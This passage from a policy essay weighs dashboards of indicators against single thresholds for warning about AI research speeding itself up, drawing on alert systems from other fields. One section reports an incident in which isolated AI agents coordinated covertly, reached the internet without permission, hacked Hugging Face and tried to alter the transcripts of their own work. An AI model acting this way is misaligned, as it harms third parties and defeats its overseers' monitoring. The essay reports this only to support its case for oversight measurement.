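Anthropic had already published part of such a dashboard in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power.

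The first of these shows why the choice of measure matters. Chan and colleagues cite a rise in the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Yet AI was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code in May. If a government had drawn its line at AI doing half the work, Anthropic would have been far past it in May as measured by code, but only about halfway to it in August as measured by work done with high-level supervision.

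OpenAI's November figures vary just as much from task to task. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs, far above their success rates on longer research tasks and on complex coding. Someone who saw only the figure for training runs might think AI had nearly taken over the research, while someone who saw only the coding figure might think that was years away. OpenAI cautioned in September that overall progress probably won't keep pace with measures of this kind, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

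*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a longer list of measures, with more emphasis on human control. Besides the extent of automation and the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues want to track what they call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose AI agents at a company submit 1,000 code changes each week, and 200 are risky enough that a person should check them. Staff check 180, leaving 20 unchecked. A year later, the agents submit 5,000 changes a week, and 1,000 need checking. With better tools, staff check 400. If the company reported only the number of checks, it could truthfully say that human oversight had more than doubled, even though the number of unchecked risky changes had risen from 20 to 600.

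Nobody can measure the oversight gap directly, so Chan and colleagues propose several partial measures. Companies could record which important decisions they leave to AI, how researchers spend their time, what AI systems have permission to do, and how often those systems try to subvert the people in charge. They could also recheck old work to count the errors their reviewers missed, though this would take the most effort. Other figures are easier to collect, such as the number of researchers and the share of the research budget spent on computing power and other capital.

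The public might never see some of the most worrying figures. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments protect trade secrets by collecting several of them confidentially, including those on subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. The confidential figures could still inform officials well, but campaigners couldn't use them to mobilize people.

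Companies currently choose what to report, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its assessment of Anthropic. The paper on the intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues calls voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven. It adds that current legal requirements either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. It therefore asks governments to consider standardized reporting to officials and outside auditors. Pachocki, who proposed a limit based on loss, co-wrote the paper, so he also wants a dashboard of indicators.

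### Reading several signs together

A long list of figures is only useful if someone knows what pattern to look for. Intelligence agencies faced this problem during the Cold War and developed a method called *indications and warning*. Analysts write down in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as canceling soldiers' leave, moving fuel toward the border and dispersing aircraft, and then watch for each step. Any one step could be innocent, because armies routinely hold exercises and move fuel. If several happen in the same week, an innocent explanation becomes less likely.

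Analysts could use the same method to warn that people are losing control of AI. They would start from a scenario in which an AI system escapes human control and work backward to what they would expect to see first. The system might gain access that nobody gave it, coordinate with other systems, attack computers outside the company, or alter the records of its actions.

AI agents have already done or attempted all of these things. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without permission. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. An analyst with a list of warning signs would have recorded four of them in this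 one incident, none of which would have shown up in pretraining loss.

The method has a weakness for AI that it didn't have in the Cold War. Analysts then could base their lists on how armies had prepared for earlier wars, but no one has yet lost control of AI in the way these new lists would try to anticipate. The items are therefore educated guesses, and the most important one may be missing. Analysts would also still have to judge how many signs are enough.

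### The line already in the law

Governments have already set single technical thresholds for AI, so it is possible to see how well such thresholds work over time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times as high, at 10^26.

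Legislators liked these numbers because they are clear-cut. Training a simple language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable value inside the model) for each token of training text. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the American line. A company can calculate this before training starts, and an auditor can check the result against the company's records.

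The thresholds measure how much computation is used to train a model, while legislators care about what the model can do. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer, including some that were among the most capable in the world. According to 机器之心's summary of his explanation, most of the growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limit on its internal pace might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one training run, though it would still need enormous computing power for experiments and other work.

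Supporters of a dashboard of indicators warn that a single line can give false comfort. In a year when Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, a legislator who asked whether a new Claude model had crossed the line would usually have learned that it hadn't.

The gap in the law is smaller than it appears. Kaplan wrote "most," so some models may well have exceeded the threshold, and under SB 53 one such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer with continuing duties. But developers must publish transparency reports only for new models above the threshold, so a company could release a leading model just below it without publishing one.

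The threshold became outdated mainly because companies learned to do more with each operation. Critics had foreseen a somewhat different problem. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the new laws assumed AI would advance through ever larger pretraining, just as that approach might be reaching its limits and companies were turning to models that reason for longer before they answer. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* adds that some techniques yield more capability than others for the same computing power, with reasoning training as the clearest example. But pretraining did not reach its limits, as the fast fall in loss that Cotra and Denain measured in 2026 shows, and California's definition also counts reinforcement learning toward the computing total.

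Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. That would cover more of today's models, but the wider coverage might not last. If software improvements keep doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, efficiency will rise tenfold in about 15 months (3.3 doublings). A model that needs 10^26 operations today would then need only 10^25, so the lower threshold would apply at the same level of capability as a 10^26 threshold does now.

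The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, treats thresholds as imperfect proxies that lawmakers still need, because a law has to specify whom it covers. It advises governments to plan for changing the thresholds and, if necessary, replacing the measure they are based on.

### A rough line can be redrawn

Supporters of a single line can also cite this history. Kaplan could show that 10^26 was out of date only because legislators had committed to a number that he could compare with his own. The threshold's flaws, and roughly how to fix them, are now known. The European Commission can change its number without a new act of parliament, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether the state should update its definitions. Legislators would still have to vote on those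 recommendations, and they would have little time to do so if a threshold lasts only 15 months.

Pretraining loss could be one of these improvements. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee who isn't sure that perplexity is the right metric for slowing AI down, but thinks it is much better than computing power alone, because so much of the acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently. Larsen and colleagues expect that developers could amend a flawed limit on loss, and add that its omissions show that it is incomplete, not that it would do harm. It could do harm if companies and governments adopted it and then lost interest in anything better, but they think the benefits of having a real standard would most likely outweigh this risk.

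*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) also suggests an answer to the forecaster who said that concrete lines drift away from the risk. The paper tries to define which uses of computing power a limit on AI progress should cover. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, even if those experts disagree about how useful a given activity is. They think no definition could pick out exactly the work that makes AI more capable. Where there is doubt, they would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through. On this view, a line that people can enforce is worth having even if it is somewhat decoupled from the risk.

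The more serious complaint is that a dashboard may never lead to a decision. An official who learns of Anthropic's 26 percent figure still doesn't know whether to act at 26 percent, 50 or 90, or whether good results on oversight should offset a high figure for automation. If nobody settles those questions in advance, a government can keep collecting better data every quarter while AI research speeds up.

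Anthropic also seems to see the need for a rule. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a cooling-off period that would make developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Kaplan supports this as well as his list of measures. The wait would give evaluators time to test the model, and it would start when training ended, even if the figures looked reassuring.

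Supporters of a dashboard can reply that people also make decisions without a clear line. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for security and alignment research. No public threshold required the delay. But outsiders can't predict when the next delay will come, as was also the case after OpenAI's pause in September.

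## The case for a single headline backed by many measures

Governments may be able to use both a single public line and a dashboard. Experts could keep all the measurements, and an official body could summarize them in one verdict for everyone else. The economist Fleurbaey argues in *On dashboards and indicators* (2026) that dashboards and single indicators belong together, partly because anyone who acts on a dashboard is already summarizing it.

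Suppose a company's AI is finishing more research tasks unaided while incidents decline, and an official lets the company go ahead with its next model. The official has decided that the decline in incidents outweighs the rise in automation, but nobody outside the office can see or dispute that judgment. They could if the office published an overall verdict. Fleurbaey thinks a headline number is of little use without a dashboard of measures behind it, because when the number drops, everybody wants to know why.

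The verdict could take four forms. The imaginary government office described earlier could average its four quarterly figures into a composite index and announce that it stands at 61. It could set a limit for each figure and announce that AI has crossed two of the four. It could declare an alert level, such as Level 3 of 5. Or it could show the figures to a panel of experts and publish their conclusion. Other fields have used each of these forms for years.

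### As vulgar as GNP

The Human Development Index is the best-known composite index designed to win attention. In 1989 the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq was planning a yearly UN report on how people live. He wanted it to make governments rely less on gross national product (GNP), a close relative of GDP, when they judged progress. Amartya Sen, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, helped devise the index but at first saw little merit in it, as he recalled in UNDP's *Human Development Report 1999*. Haq's report would be full of detailed tables, and Sen wondered why anyone would highlight a crude number that captured so little of them.

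Haq agreed that the number was crude, but he expected people to look respectfully at the tables and then go back to GNP whenever they needed a summary. He thought only another single number could compete, and he wanted one with "the same level of vulgarity as GNP."

The index, published in 1990, ranks countries by a combination of life expectancy, education and income. Sen recalled in Democracy Uprising's *From Within the Labyrinth, A Call for Human Development* (2005) that people rarely noticed UN reports, but virtually every newspaper in the world covered the one with the index. He admitted that Haq had been exactly right and that the index had drawn readers into the tables. But in *A Decade of Human Development* (2000), Sen warned that it would be "a great mistake to concentrate too much" on the index, because the real merit of the approach was that it paid attention to many things at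 once.

It is harder to show that the index changed policy. UNDP, the UN agency that publishes the report, gives the example of Madhya Pradesh, an Indian state that produced its own human development report in 1995. Social services later made up more than 42 percent of the state's planned investment, up from 19 percent in the previous plan. But UNDP was assessing its own project, and spending might have risen anyway. Even if the state's report caused the increase, the index may not have been the reason, because the report contained much more than an index.

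### The experts who couldn't pick a number

Sen later led a commission with Joseph Stiglitz and Jean-Paul Fitoussi that in 2009 advised the French government to use a dashboard to measure progress. Their report compares a single number to a car meter that adds speed to the fuel left in the tank, in a passage quoted in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists*. A driver who saw 90 on that meter might be going 80 with the tank nearly empty, or 40 with plenty of fuel.

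The commission also recognized that a dashboard lacks what it called "the powerful attraction of a single headline figure." Fleurbaey quotes this remark and points to the commission's seldom-quoted recommendation that statistical offices supply the data for several summary indexes. On the environment, the commission wanted a clear indicator of how close the world is to danger, according to ESDN's *12 Stiglitz Sen Fitoussi Commission Recommendations*.

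In May 2025 the UN Secretary-General appointed another group of experts, including Stiglitz, to propose measures that go beyond GDP. *Counting What Counts* (2026), the report of this High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, describes GDP as "the number by which the world judges itself," 36 years after Haq set out to end its dominance. The group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, ranging from greenhouse gas emissions to loneliness. It concedes that if one indicator improves while another gets worse, the dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall. It therefore recommended developing a few headline figures to publish alongside GDP, but after long deliberation its members couldn't agree on which ones.

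A simple candidate for the headline measure starts from household income per person, lowers it for countries with more inequality than a global reference level, and raises it for countries with less. A broader candidate also subtracts for poor results in areas such as health or the environment. Somebody has to decide how much a given amount of inequality should lower a country's score, and that can't be settled with better statistics.

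Fleurbaey, who advised the group, doubts that a society with many moral views could agree on one number. He would give every reasonable school of thought its own headline and dashboard. On the measure he suggests for libertarians, a rich person who pays a lot of tax can count as worse off than a poor person who pays little.

People who worry about AI are divided too. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would base the headline on measures of human review and incidents, while someone who fears that a rival country will get ahead would base it on measures of capabilities. Publishing both headlines might be fair, but whenever they diverged, each side would quote its own. Legislators would then again be arguing about different questions, which a single headline is supposed to prevent.

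The UN group also attributes part of GDP's influence to its quarterly publication. Several of the group's own indicators run two to four years behind. The runaway scenario that Chan and colleagues calculated lasts only 17 months, so a headline AI indicator with a two-year delay would come out after the scenario had ended.

### Seven of nine, and 85 seconds

Environmental scientists have had more success making news with a dashboard, because they count how many limits humanity has crossed. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed "planetary boundaries" for nine natural processes and systems, including the climate, the ozone layer and fresh water. They judged that humanity had crossed three. Scientists put the count at six in 2023 and seven in 2025, when they added ocean acidification. Reporters can easily write that humanity has crossed "seven of nine" boundaries without explaining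 aragonite saturation, the measure behind the ocean limit.

The count of crossed limits can rise without the planet getting worse. In 2009 the scientists had no limit for chemical pollution, so they couldn't count it as crossed, but they did once they had worked out how to assess it. The count also doesn't show whether a crossed limit is being exceeded by more each year. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose every year from 2009 to 2025, but climate counted as one crossed limit throughout. A count of AI limits would probably also jump whenever evaluators learned to test for something new.

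There is little evidence that the count of crossed boundaries has changed policy. The phrase has entered European Union law through a 2022 environmental program that aims for people to live well "within the planetary boundaries" by 2050. But it is hard to find a measure that any government took because the count had risen from three to six. Of the nine boundaries, the ozone layer shows the clearest recovery, and governments signed the treaty that protects it in 1987, 22 years before anyone published the count.

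The Doomsday Clock shows a panel's judgment of how close humanity is to destroying itself. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by researchers from the atomic bomb project, first put the clock on its cover in 1947. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, set it at seven minutes to midnight because that looked good to her eye. A board of experts now sets the time, and in January 2026 it chose 85 seconds to midnight, the closest so far. Everyone understands that midnight means catastrophe, but no measurement could show that the clock should be set at 100 seconds instead of 85.

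The Doomsday Clock has mostly moved in response to policy. The *Bulletin* moved it back after three nuclear powers banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and again in 1991 after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals. There is no good evidence that a government has changed its policy because the clock moved. The clock also doesn't work as an alarm in a fast crisis. It stood at seven minutes to midnight both before and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

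One advantage of a panel for AI is that its members could study evidence that companies won't publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic worked roughly this way, with broad conclusions made public and most of the best evidence redacted. But the public would have to trust the people who had seen the evidence, and it lost that kind of trust in American terrorism alerts.

### Why people stopped responding to orange

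On March 12, 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the White House announced a five-color scale of terrorism risk, from green (low) to red (severe). The government abandoned it in 2011. In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen explain why it had failed well before then.

In March 2003, 73 percent of Americans could name the current color level. But in polls from around that time, only 57 percent thought the system gave them useful information, and only 9 percent had changed anything in their daily routines. The warning was easy to remember but gave people almost nothing to do. Over one holiday season, the government raised the level but advised the public to go ahead with their usual activities and trips.

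In large national exercises in both 2003 and 2005, government agencies were also unsure which protective measures a red alert called for. The presidential directive that set up the colors didn't define a "high" or "severe" risk, so nobody outside the government could check whether a change in the alert level was justified.

Some of the changes had little to do with new threats. In February 2003 the administration lowered the level from orange to yellow so that it could return to orange, rather than go to red, when the Iraq war began. After the London bombings of July 2005, it raised the level for public transportation, although the secretary of homeland security said there was no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. A month later he lowered it because there was no specific threat. By August 2004, 38 percent of likely voters believed the government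 might be using the alerts for political reasons.

Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes' rule to show how this kind of distrust makes people stop responding. The probability of an attack, once there is an alert, is

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

Suppose a police chief thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an attack somewhere in the country in any given month. She expects the government to issue an alert before 80 percent of attacks, but also in 5 percent of the months when no attack is coming. After an alert, she should put the chance of an attack at about 14 percent. If a run of false alarms persuades her that the government issues alerts in 30 percent of those months, the same alert should raise her estimate to only about 2.6 percent. If 50 cities are equally likely targets, the chance of an attack on hers is then about 1 in 2,000.

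Real police departments behaved much like this. Phoenix put its officers on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert, but not for later ones. By mid-2007 there had been eight orange alerts, and none had ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell. Even a successful alert can damage trust, because if it scares the attackers off, nothing happens and it looks like another false alarm.

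An official task force found that public attitudes to the system ranged from indifference to a disturbing lack of confidence, according to Security Debrief. The Washington Times (2011) quoted Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, as saying the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics." By April 2011 the level had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else.

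Her new system fixed the most obvious faults. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011), each alert would describe the threat, list steps people could take, and carry an end date. But the department would issue one only for a specific or credible threat. Four years later, *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) found that the system had not issued any alerts.

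Shapiro and Cohen had instead proposed that federal officials agree in advance with local governments and companies on the measures available at each alert level and the kind of intelligence that would justify each measure. More expensive measures would require stronger evidence. If the government then asked a chemical plant to double its guards, the owner could infer how serious the threat was without seeing any secret intelligence. French alert levels already worked partly this way, since each one required specific actions, such as replacing garbage bins with plastic bags. Being able to infer how serious a threat is without seeing the evidence could be useful for AI, where companies keep much of the evidence to themselves.

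### What a reader learns from 154

The Epoch Capabilities Index could already serve as a headline number for AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which combines results from about 40 tests to give each of about 200 models a single score, much like a chess player's rating. Ho and colleagues admit that one number over-simplifies what a model can do, but the resulting ranking is plausible.

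On Epoch AI's list, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores about 154. Epoch set one model at 130 and another at 150 and placed the rest in relation to them. The ratio of two scores is meaningless because the scale, like Celsius, has an arbitrary zero. A newspaper reader could easily miss this and wrongly conclude that AI had become 22 percent better.

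Chess players understand ratings because they know what it is like to play someone rated 2,000. Most voters have no such experience with an AI score of 154, so they couldn't tell from it whether AI can do a week of research alone or whether anyone still checks its work.

The score's rate of change makes a better headline. Epoch found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the latest two years of its data as in the two years before, and it dates the acceleration to April 2024. Readers can understand "twice as fast" without knowing the units, as they can with the sevenfold speedup in pretraining loss.

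Ho and colleagues suggest that the index could also give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. In their simulations, they could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. In the 17-month scenario, efficiency is improving more than twice as fast as today after about ten and a half months. If the index took another two or three months to show this, governments would have about four months left. They might have less, because the simulations used a sudden jump, and a gradual acceleration could be harder to detect. The public index would also miss unreleased models unless companies disclosed their scores, as Kaplan did for three of Anthropic's.

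Even a timely index wouldn't specify what anyone should do. A staged scale could, if it avoided the mistakes made with the colors. Each level would have to specify the evidence that triggers it, what companies and the government must then do, and what would bring the level down again. The scale below is invented, and setting real thresholds would take a great deal of work.

| Level | Evidence | Required response | What lowers it |
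|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People check nearly all risky work by AI | Companies report their figures every quarter | |
| 2 | The amount of unchecked risky work rises for two quarters in a row | Companies report monthly and give outside evaluators access | The amount falls for two quarters |
| 3 | Unchecked work is still rising, and AI is improving twice as fast as a year earlier | Companies wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and legislators meet within two weeks | Evaluators confirm that checking has caught up |
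| 4 | Evaluators can no longer tell whether people control the research | Companies stop training new models | A regulator approves a restart |

Most of the evidence in the table concerns how well people are keeping up with AI, because AI's capabilities rarely decline. If the scale tracked capabilities alone, it would rise to the highest level and stay there, and people would get used to Level 4 as they got used to yellow and orange.

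The table lists no actions for the public, since a household can't do much to protect itself from what happens inside an AI company. But voters could use the level to check on their government without understanding the measurements. If legislators had promised to meet within two weeks of Level 3, anyone could see whether they kept that promise.

The responses to each warning level would be the hardest part to agree on. The designers of the color system planned to include responses and gave agencies and local officials twelve months to say what they would do at each level. The agencies had more urgent work and never wrote the plans. Shapiro and Cohen point out that local governments would have borne all the costs of writing the plans and received nothing in return, so they suggest making participation a condition of federal security grants. AI companies don't need those grants, but a government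 could make it a condition of its own contracts with them.

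## What moves voters and legislators

A staged alert scale could only put pressure on a government if voters noticed the level and legislators worried about how voters would react. Supporters of a single milestone make much the same assumption. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption in studies of school ratings, hurricane warnings and human trafficking, and found that simple public verdicts change what people think and may change what governments do. Many political scientists would still expect the format of an AI warning to matter less than the next disaster or election.

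### An A, 90 percent or "Advanced"

American states have to publish report cards on their public schools, but they can choose the format. Louisiana has used letter grades, Wisconsin has used labels such as "Exceeding Expectations," and California has used an index from 200 to 1000. Jacobsen, Snyder and Saultz (2014), in *Informing or shaping public opinion*, tested whether the format affects how people judge a school. They asked a nationally representative sample of more than 1,100 people to rate a school's quality after seeing its report card. Each person saw one randomly chosen format: a letter grade, the percentage of students who met the state's goals, or a label such as "Advanced" or "Basic."

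People who saw a school graded A were significantly more satisfied with it than people who saw "90% proficient" or "Advanced", which should mean the same thing, the researchers explained in Kappan, an education magazine. At the lower end, a C left people much less satisfied than "Basic" did. REL Mid-Atlantic (2021), a federally funded education laboratory, sums up the finding by saying that letter grades led people to judge both good and bad schools more extremely.

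This is encouraging for anyone who wants a warning to rouse people, but the experiment didn't compare one clear line with many indicators. Everyone saw a single summary of the school, and nobody saw a page of separate measures without a verdict. Jacobsen and colleagues tested legibility by comparing a familiar summary with less familiar ones. The schools were also hypothetical, and a lower opinion of a school may not lead anyone to vote differently.

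The researchers saw something closer to a dashboard in Kentucky, where a printed school report card could run past 45 pages. They sat in on a course that taught parents how to read the cards, and the parents still felt overwhelmed afterward. One complained that the letter grade, ranking, percentile and raw score supported many different interpretations. But the parents didn't trust sharp lines either. One couldn't see why a school with 61.2 points needed improvement while a school with 61.8 was proficient. Some ended up doubting the whole report card, which should worry both those who want one clear line for AI warnings and those who want many indicators.

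*Making the Grade* (Henderson and Davis, 2024) is the best source on the size of the effect. In a 2016 telephone survey of 1,001 people in Louisiana, Henderson and Davis told half the respondents the grade the state had given their school district. Only bad news changed opinion. People who heard that their district had a C were less likely to give their local schools an A, but hearing that it had an A didn't make people any less likely to give them a D or an F.

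Louisiana rated districts with stars before it adopted letter grades, so Henderson and Davis could also compare surveys from the two periods. A district with about 40 percent of students at grade level was labeled "academically unacceptable" under the old system and got a D under the new one. In such districts, people's average opinion of their schools was 0.41 points lower under the letter grades, on a five-point scale (about a third of a standard deviation). A district with 75 percent at grade level got three stars under the old system and an A under the new one, and opinion there was 0.23 points higher under the letter grades.

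Oddly, a D does more damage than "academically unacceptable." Henderson and Davis think this is because everyone who has been to school knows what a D means. But the two sets of surveys were six years apart, and other things may have changed in Louisiana during that time.

An AI milestone would have no such history. OpenAI's "research intern" gives people some idea of what the milestone means because they already know the job, but they have no similar reference for a loss of 0.70. This suggests that a warning's familiarity matters at least as much as whether it is a single number.

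The effects on voting are less consistent. According to earlier research that Henderson and Davis review, school ratings affected election results in North Carolina, while in South Carolina the effect varied from one election to the next. In Ohio, they affected votes on school taxes but not votes for school boards. States also don't always keep a format that gets attention. Of the twenty that adopted letter grades, nine have since repealed them.

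When New York City changed its school grading rules so that fewer schools could get an A or a B, more than 71 percent of elementary schools dropped to a lower grade. Parents' satisfaction fell on average, even though test results were mixed and some had improved. Whoever sets the thresholds for an AI scale could likewise alarm or calm the public without any change in AI.

### One category for a storm

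Hurricane scales offer a closer comparison between one measure and several. The Saffir-Simpson categories, from 1 to 5, depend only on wind speed. But wind causes about 8 percent of hurricane deaths in the United States, while storm surge causes 49 percent and rain 27 percent. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,800 people as only a Category 3. Like a limit on training computation, the scale relies on something that can be measured precisely but doesn't cause most of the harm.

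*An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) tested a replacement for the existing hurricane scale. The new scale grades wind, surge and rain separately, then combines them into an overall category. That category is never lower than the worst of the three, and it goes up by one if two of them tie at 3 or above. An invented storm, Nu, with Category 1 winds, a Category 4 surge and Category 5 rain, is a Category 1 on the old scale and a Category 5 on the new one.

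About 4,000 people in coastal states each read warnings for ten such storms, on either the old scale or the new one. Both groups saw the same wind speeds, surge heights and rainfall. People using the new scale identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for people using the old scale. For the four storms that the new scale put at least two categories higher, people using the new scale rated their intention to evacuate at 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 for the other group.

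Mol and colleagues had expected the new scale to make no difference for two storms that had the same category on both scales, but people using it were less inclined to leave (2.7, compared with 3.1). The researchers suspect that winds of 120 miles an hour sound terrifying until someone labels them "only" Category 3. This calming effect was twice as large as the alarming one. An AI dashboard might likewise frighten people less once an official had summarized it as Level 2 of 4.

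The new scale combines an overall category with a grade for each hazard. Participants saw both, so the experiment can't show which one helped. They were also responding to imaginary storms, and none of them had to evacuate.

A National Hurricane Center spokesperson told WUSF (2025), a public radio station in Florida, that the center's products focus on individual hazards instead of the category. But many people base their decision to evacuate on the category, Jennifer Collins, who co-authored the experiment, told the University of South Florida. In surveys that she and others conducted on Hurricanes Laura and Sally, some people said they typically leave only for a Category 3 or higher. That is a poor trigger for evacuation, because Sally was a Category 2 and brought about 30 inches of rain.

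### The watch list

The best evidence on whether a public verdict can get legislation passed comes from a US effort to shame other governments over human trafficking. Since 2001, the State Department has published a yearly report that places countries in tiers, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 it added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3.

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, regard the top of the watch list as a bright line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They tracked 160 countries from 2000 to 2011 and recorded when each one made every form of human trafficking a crime. By 2011, 107 had done so. The table shows how much more likely a country with each rating was to pass such a law in a given year than a country that wasn't in the report. The last column applies those ratios to an invented case in which a country that isn't in the report has a 2 percent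 chance.

| Rating | Likelihood compared with an unlisted country | Chance per year in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 3.4 times | 7% |
| Tier 2 | 1.9 times | 4% |
| Watch list | 4.9 times | 10% |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 times | 14% |

A country on the watch list was about 2.6 times as likely to act as a country just above it in Tier 2. This is some of the strongest evidence that a line can matter politically. But even Tier 1 countries acted more often than unlisted ones, perhaps to protect their good rating. On average, being in the report made a country three to four times as likely to pass a law. So regular monitoring itself seems to have had an effect, as supporters of a dashboard would hope.

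The State Department didn't assign the ratings at random, and Kelley and Simmons say they can't establish causation from their statistics, but they ruled out some other explanations. The main results held when they left out the European Union, whose members had their own obligations to pass such laws, and countries that were always in Tier 1 or always in Tier 3. Countries with low ratings could lose American aid, but the United States rarely imposed that penalty, and being in the report was also linked to new laws in countries that received no aid. Countries that pass such laws may still fail to enforce them.

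The watch list also had two advantages that an AI milestone would lack: it named particular governments, and they knew how to get off it. Pakistan's Interior Ministry issued a press release taking credit for the country's upgrade and improved stature in the world, but no minister could take credit for moving AI back below a threshold. A yearly rating of how well each government, or each company, supervises AI research would be closer to the watch list.

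Public shaming also worked slowly. A country's first drop to the watch list or below had no clear effect in the following year, but made a law about twice as likely by the third year. In the runaway scenario that Chan and colleagues calculated, AI research would have doubled nine times in half that time.

### What people already think about AI

No published experiment appears to compare one AI milestone with several indicators. The nearest studies vary the subject of a warning instead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern grows when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They argue that talk of extinction hasn't produced lasting mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. The tendency to underestimate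 exponential growth is also a problem for warnings that AI is speeding up its own development.

Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about AI's near and distant dangers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People stayed concerned about AI's present problems even after reading dramatic warnings about its future, according to a summary by DIZH, a Zurich initiative on digital research. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discourse shouldn't be "either-or."

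Changing what people believe is easier than changing what they want governments to do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 percent. But the audience had chosen to attend, and nobody tracked whether they later contacted legislators. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested a similar question on climate by having American parents read letters supposedly written by people in 2050. The letters made the parents feel more for those people, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations.

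Support for AI regulation is already high. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which was better. One proposal might put safety first and leave enforcement to national governments, while the other put innovation first and let companies regulate themselves under an international agreement. Because the features varied independently, they could work out how much each mattered.

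People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 percent of the time and proposals that put innovation first about 44 percent of the time, a gap roughly four times as large as for any other feature. Americans were among those who favored safety most strongly. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Political leaning made no difference to these choices. But the questions were about AI at work, in policing and in war, so the answers don't show what people think about AI that does AI research.

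The public differs from AI developers mainly in what it expects next. Anthropic polled its own staff and US adults in August 2026 and published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Most people would therefore learn little from a dashboard of current abilities. They are more likely to lack a sense of how fast AI is advancing, which a figure such as "seven times faster" could give them.

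If most people already want rules for AI, something other than a weak warning may be holding governments back. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinions about regulation have shifted with perceived risks and prominent events.

### Waiting for a window

Many political scientists think events matter more than the format of a warning. John Kingdon interviewed people in Washington who worked on health and transportation policy in the late 1970s for his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). In his account, three things happen more or less separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out solutions, and elections and public moods change what is politically possible. A law has a chance when somebody brings all three together during a short *policy window*. The specialists have often had their favorite solution ready for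 years and are waiting for a problem to attach it to.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looks more closely at the events that open these windows. A *focusing event* is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of it at about the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 was one. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act within a year and a half of the spill. But Birkland didn't think an event alone was enough. Scientists and engineers kept pressing for better policy after earthquakes, while hurricanes had no comparable group, and Congress responded to the two differently.

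The standard example is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched on October 4, 1957. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. People who want a public line for AI often hope for a "Sputnik moment".

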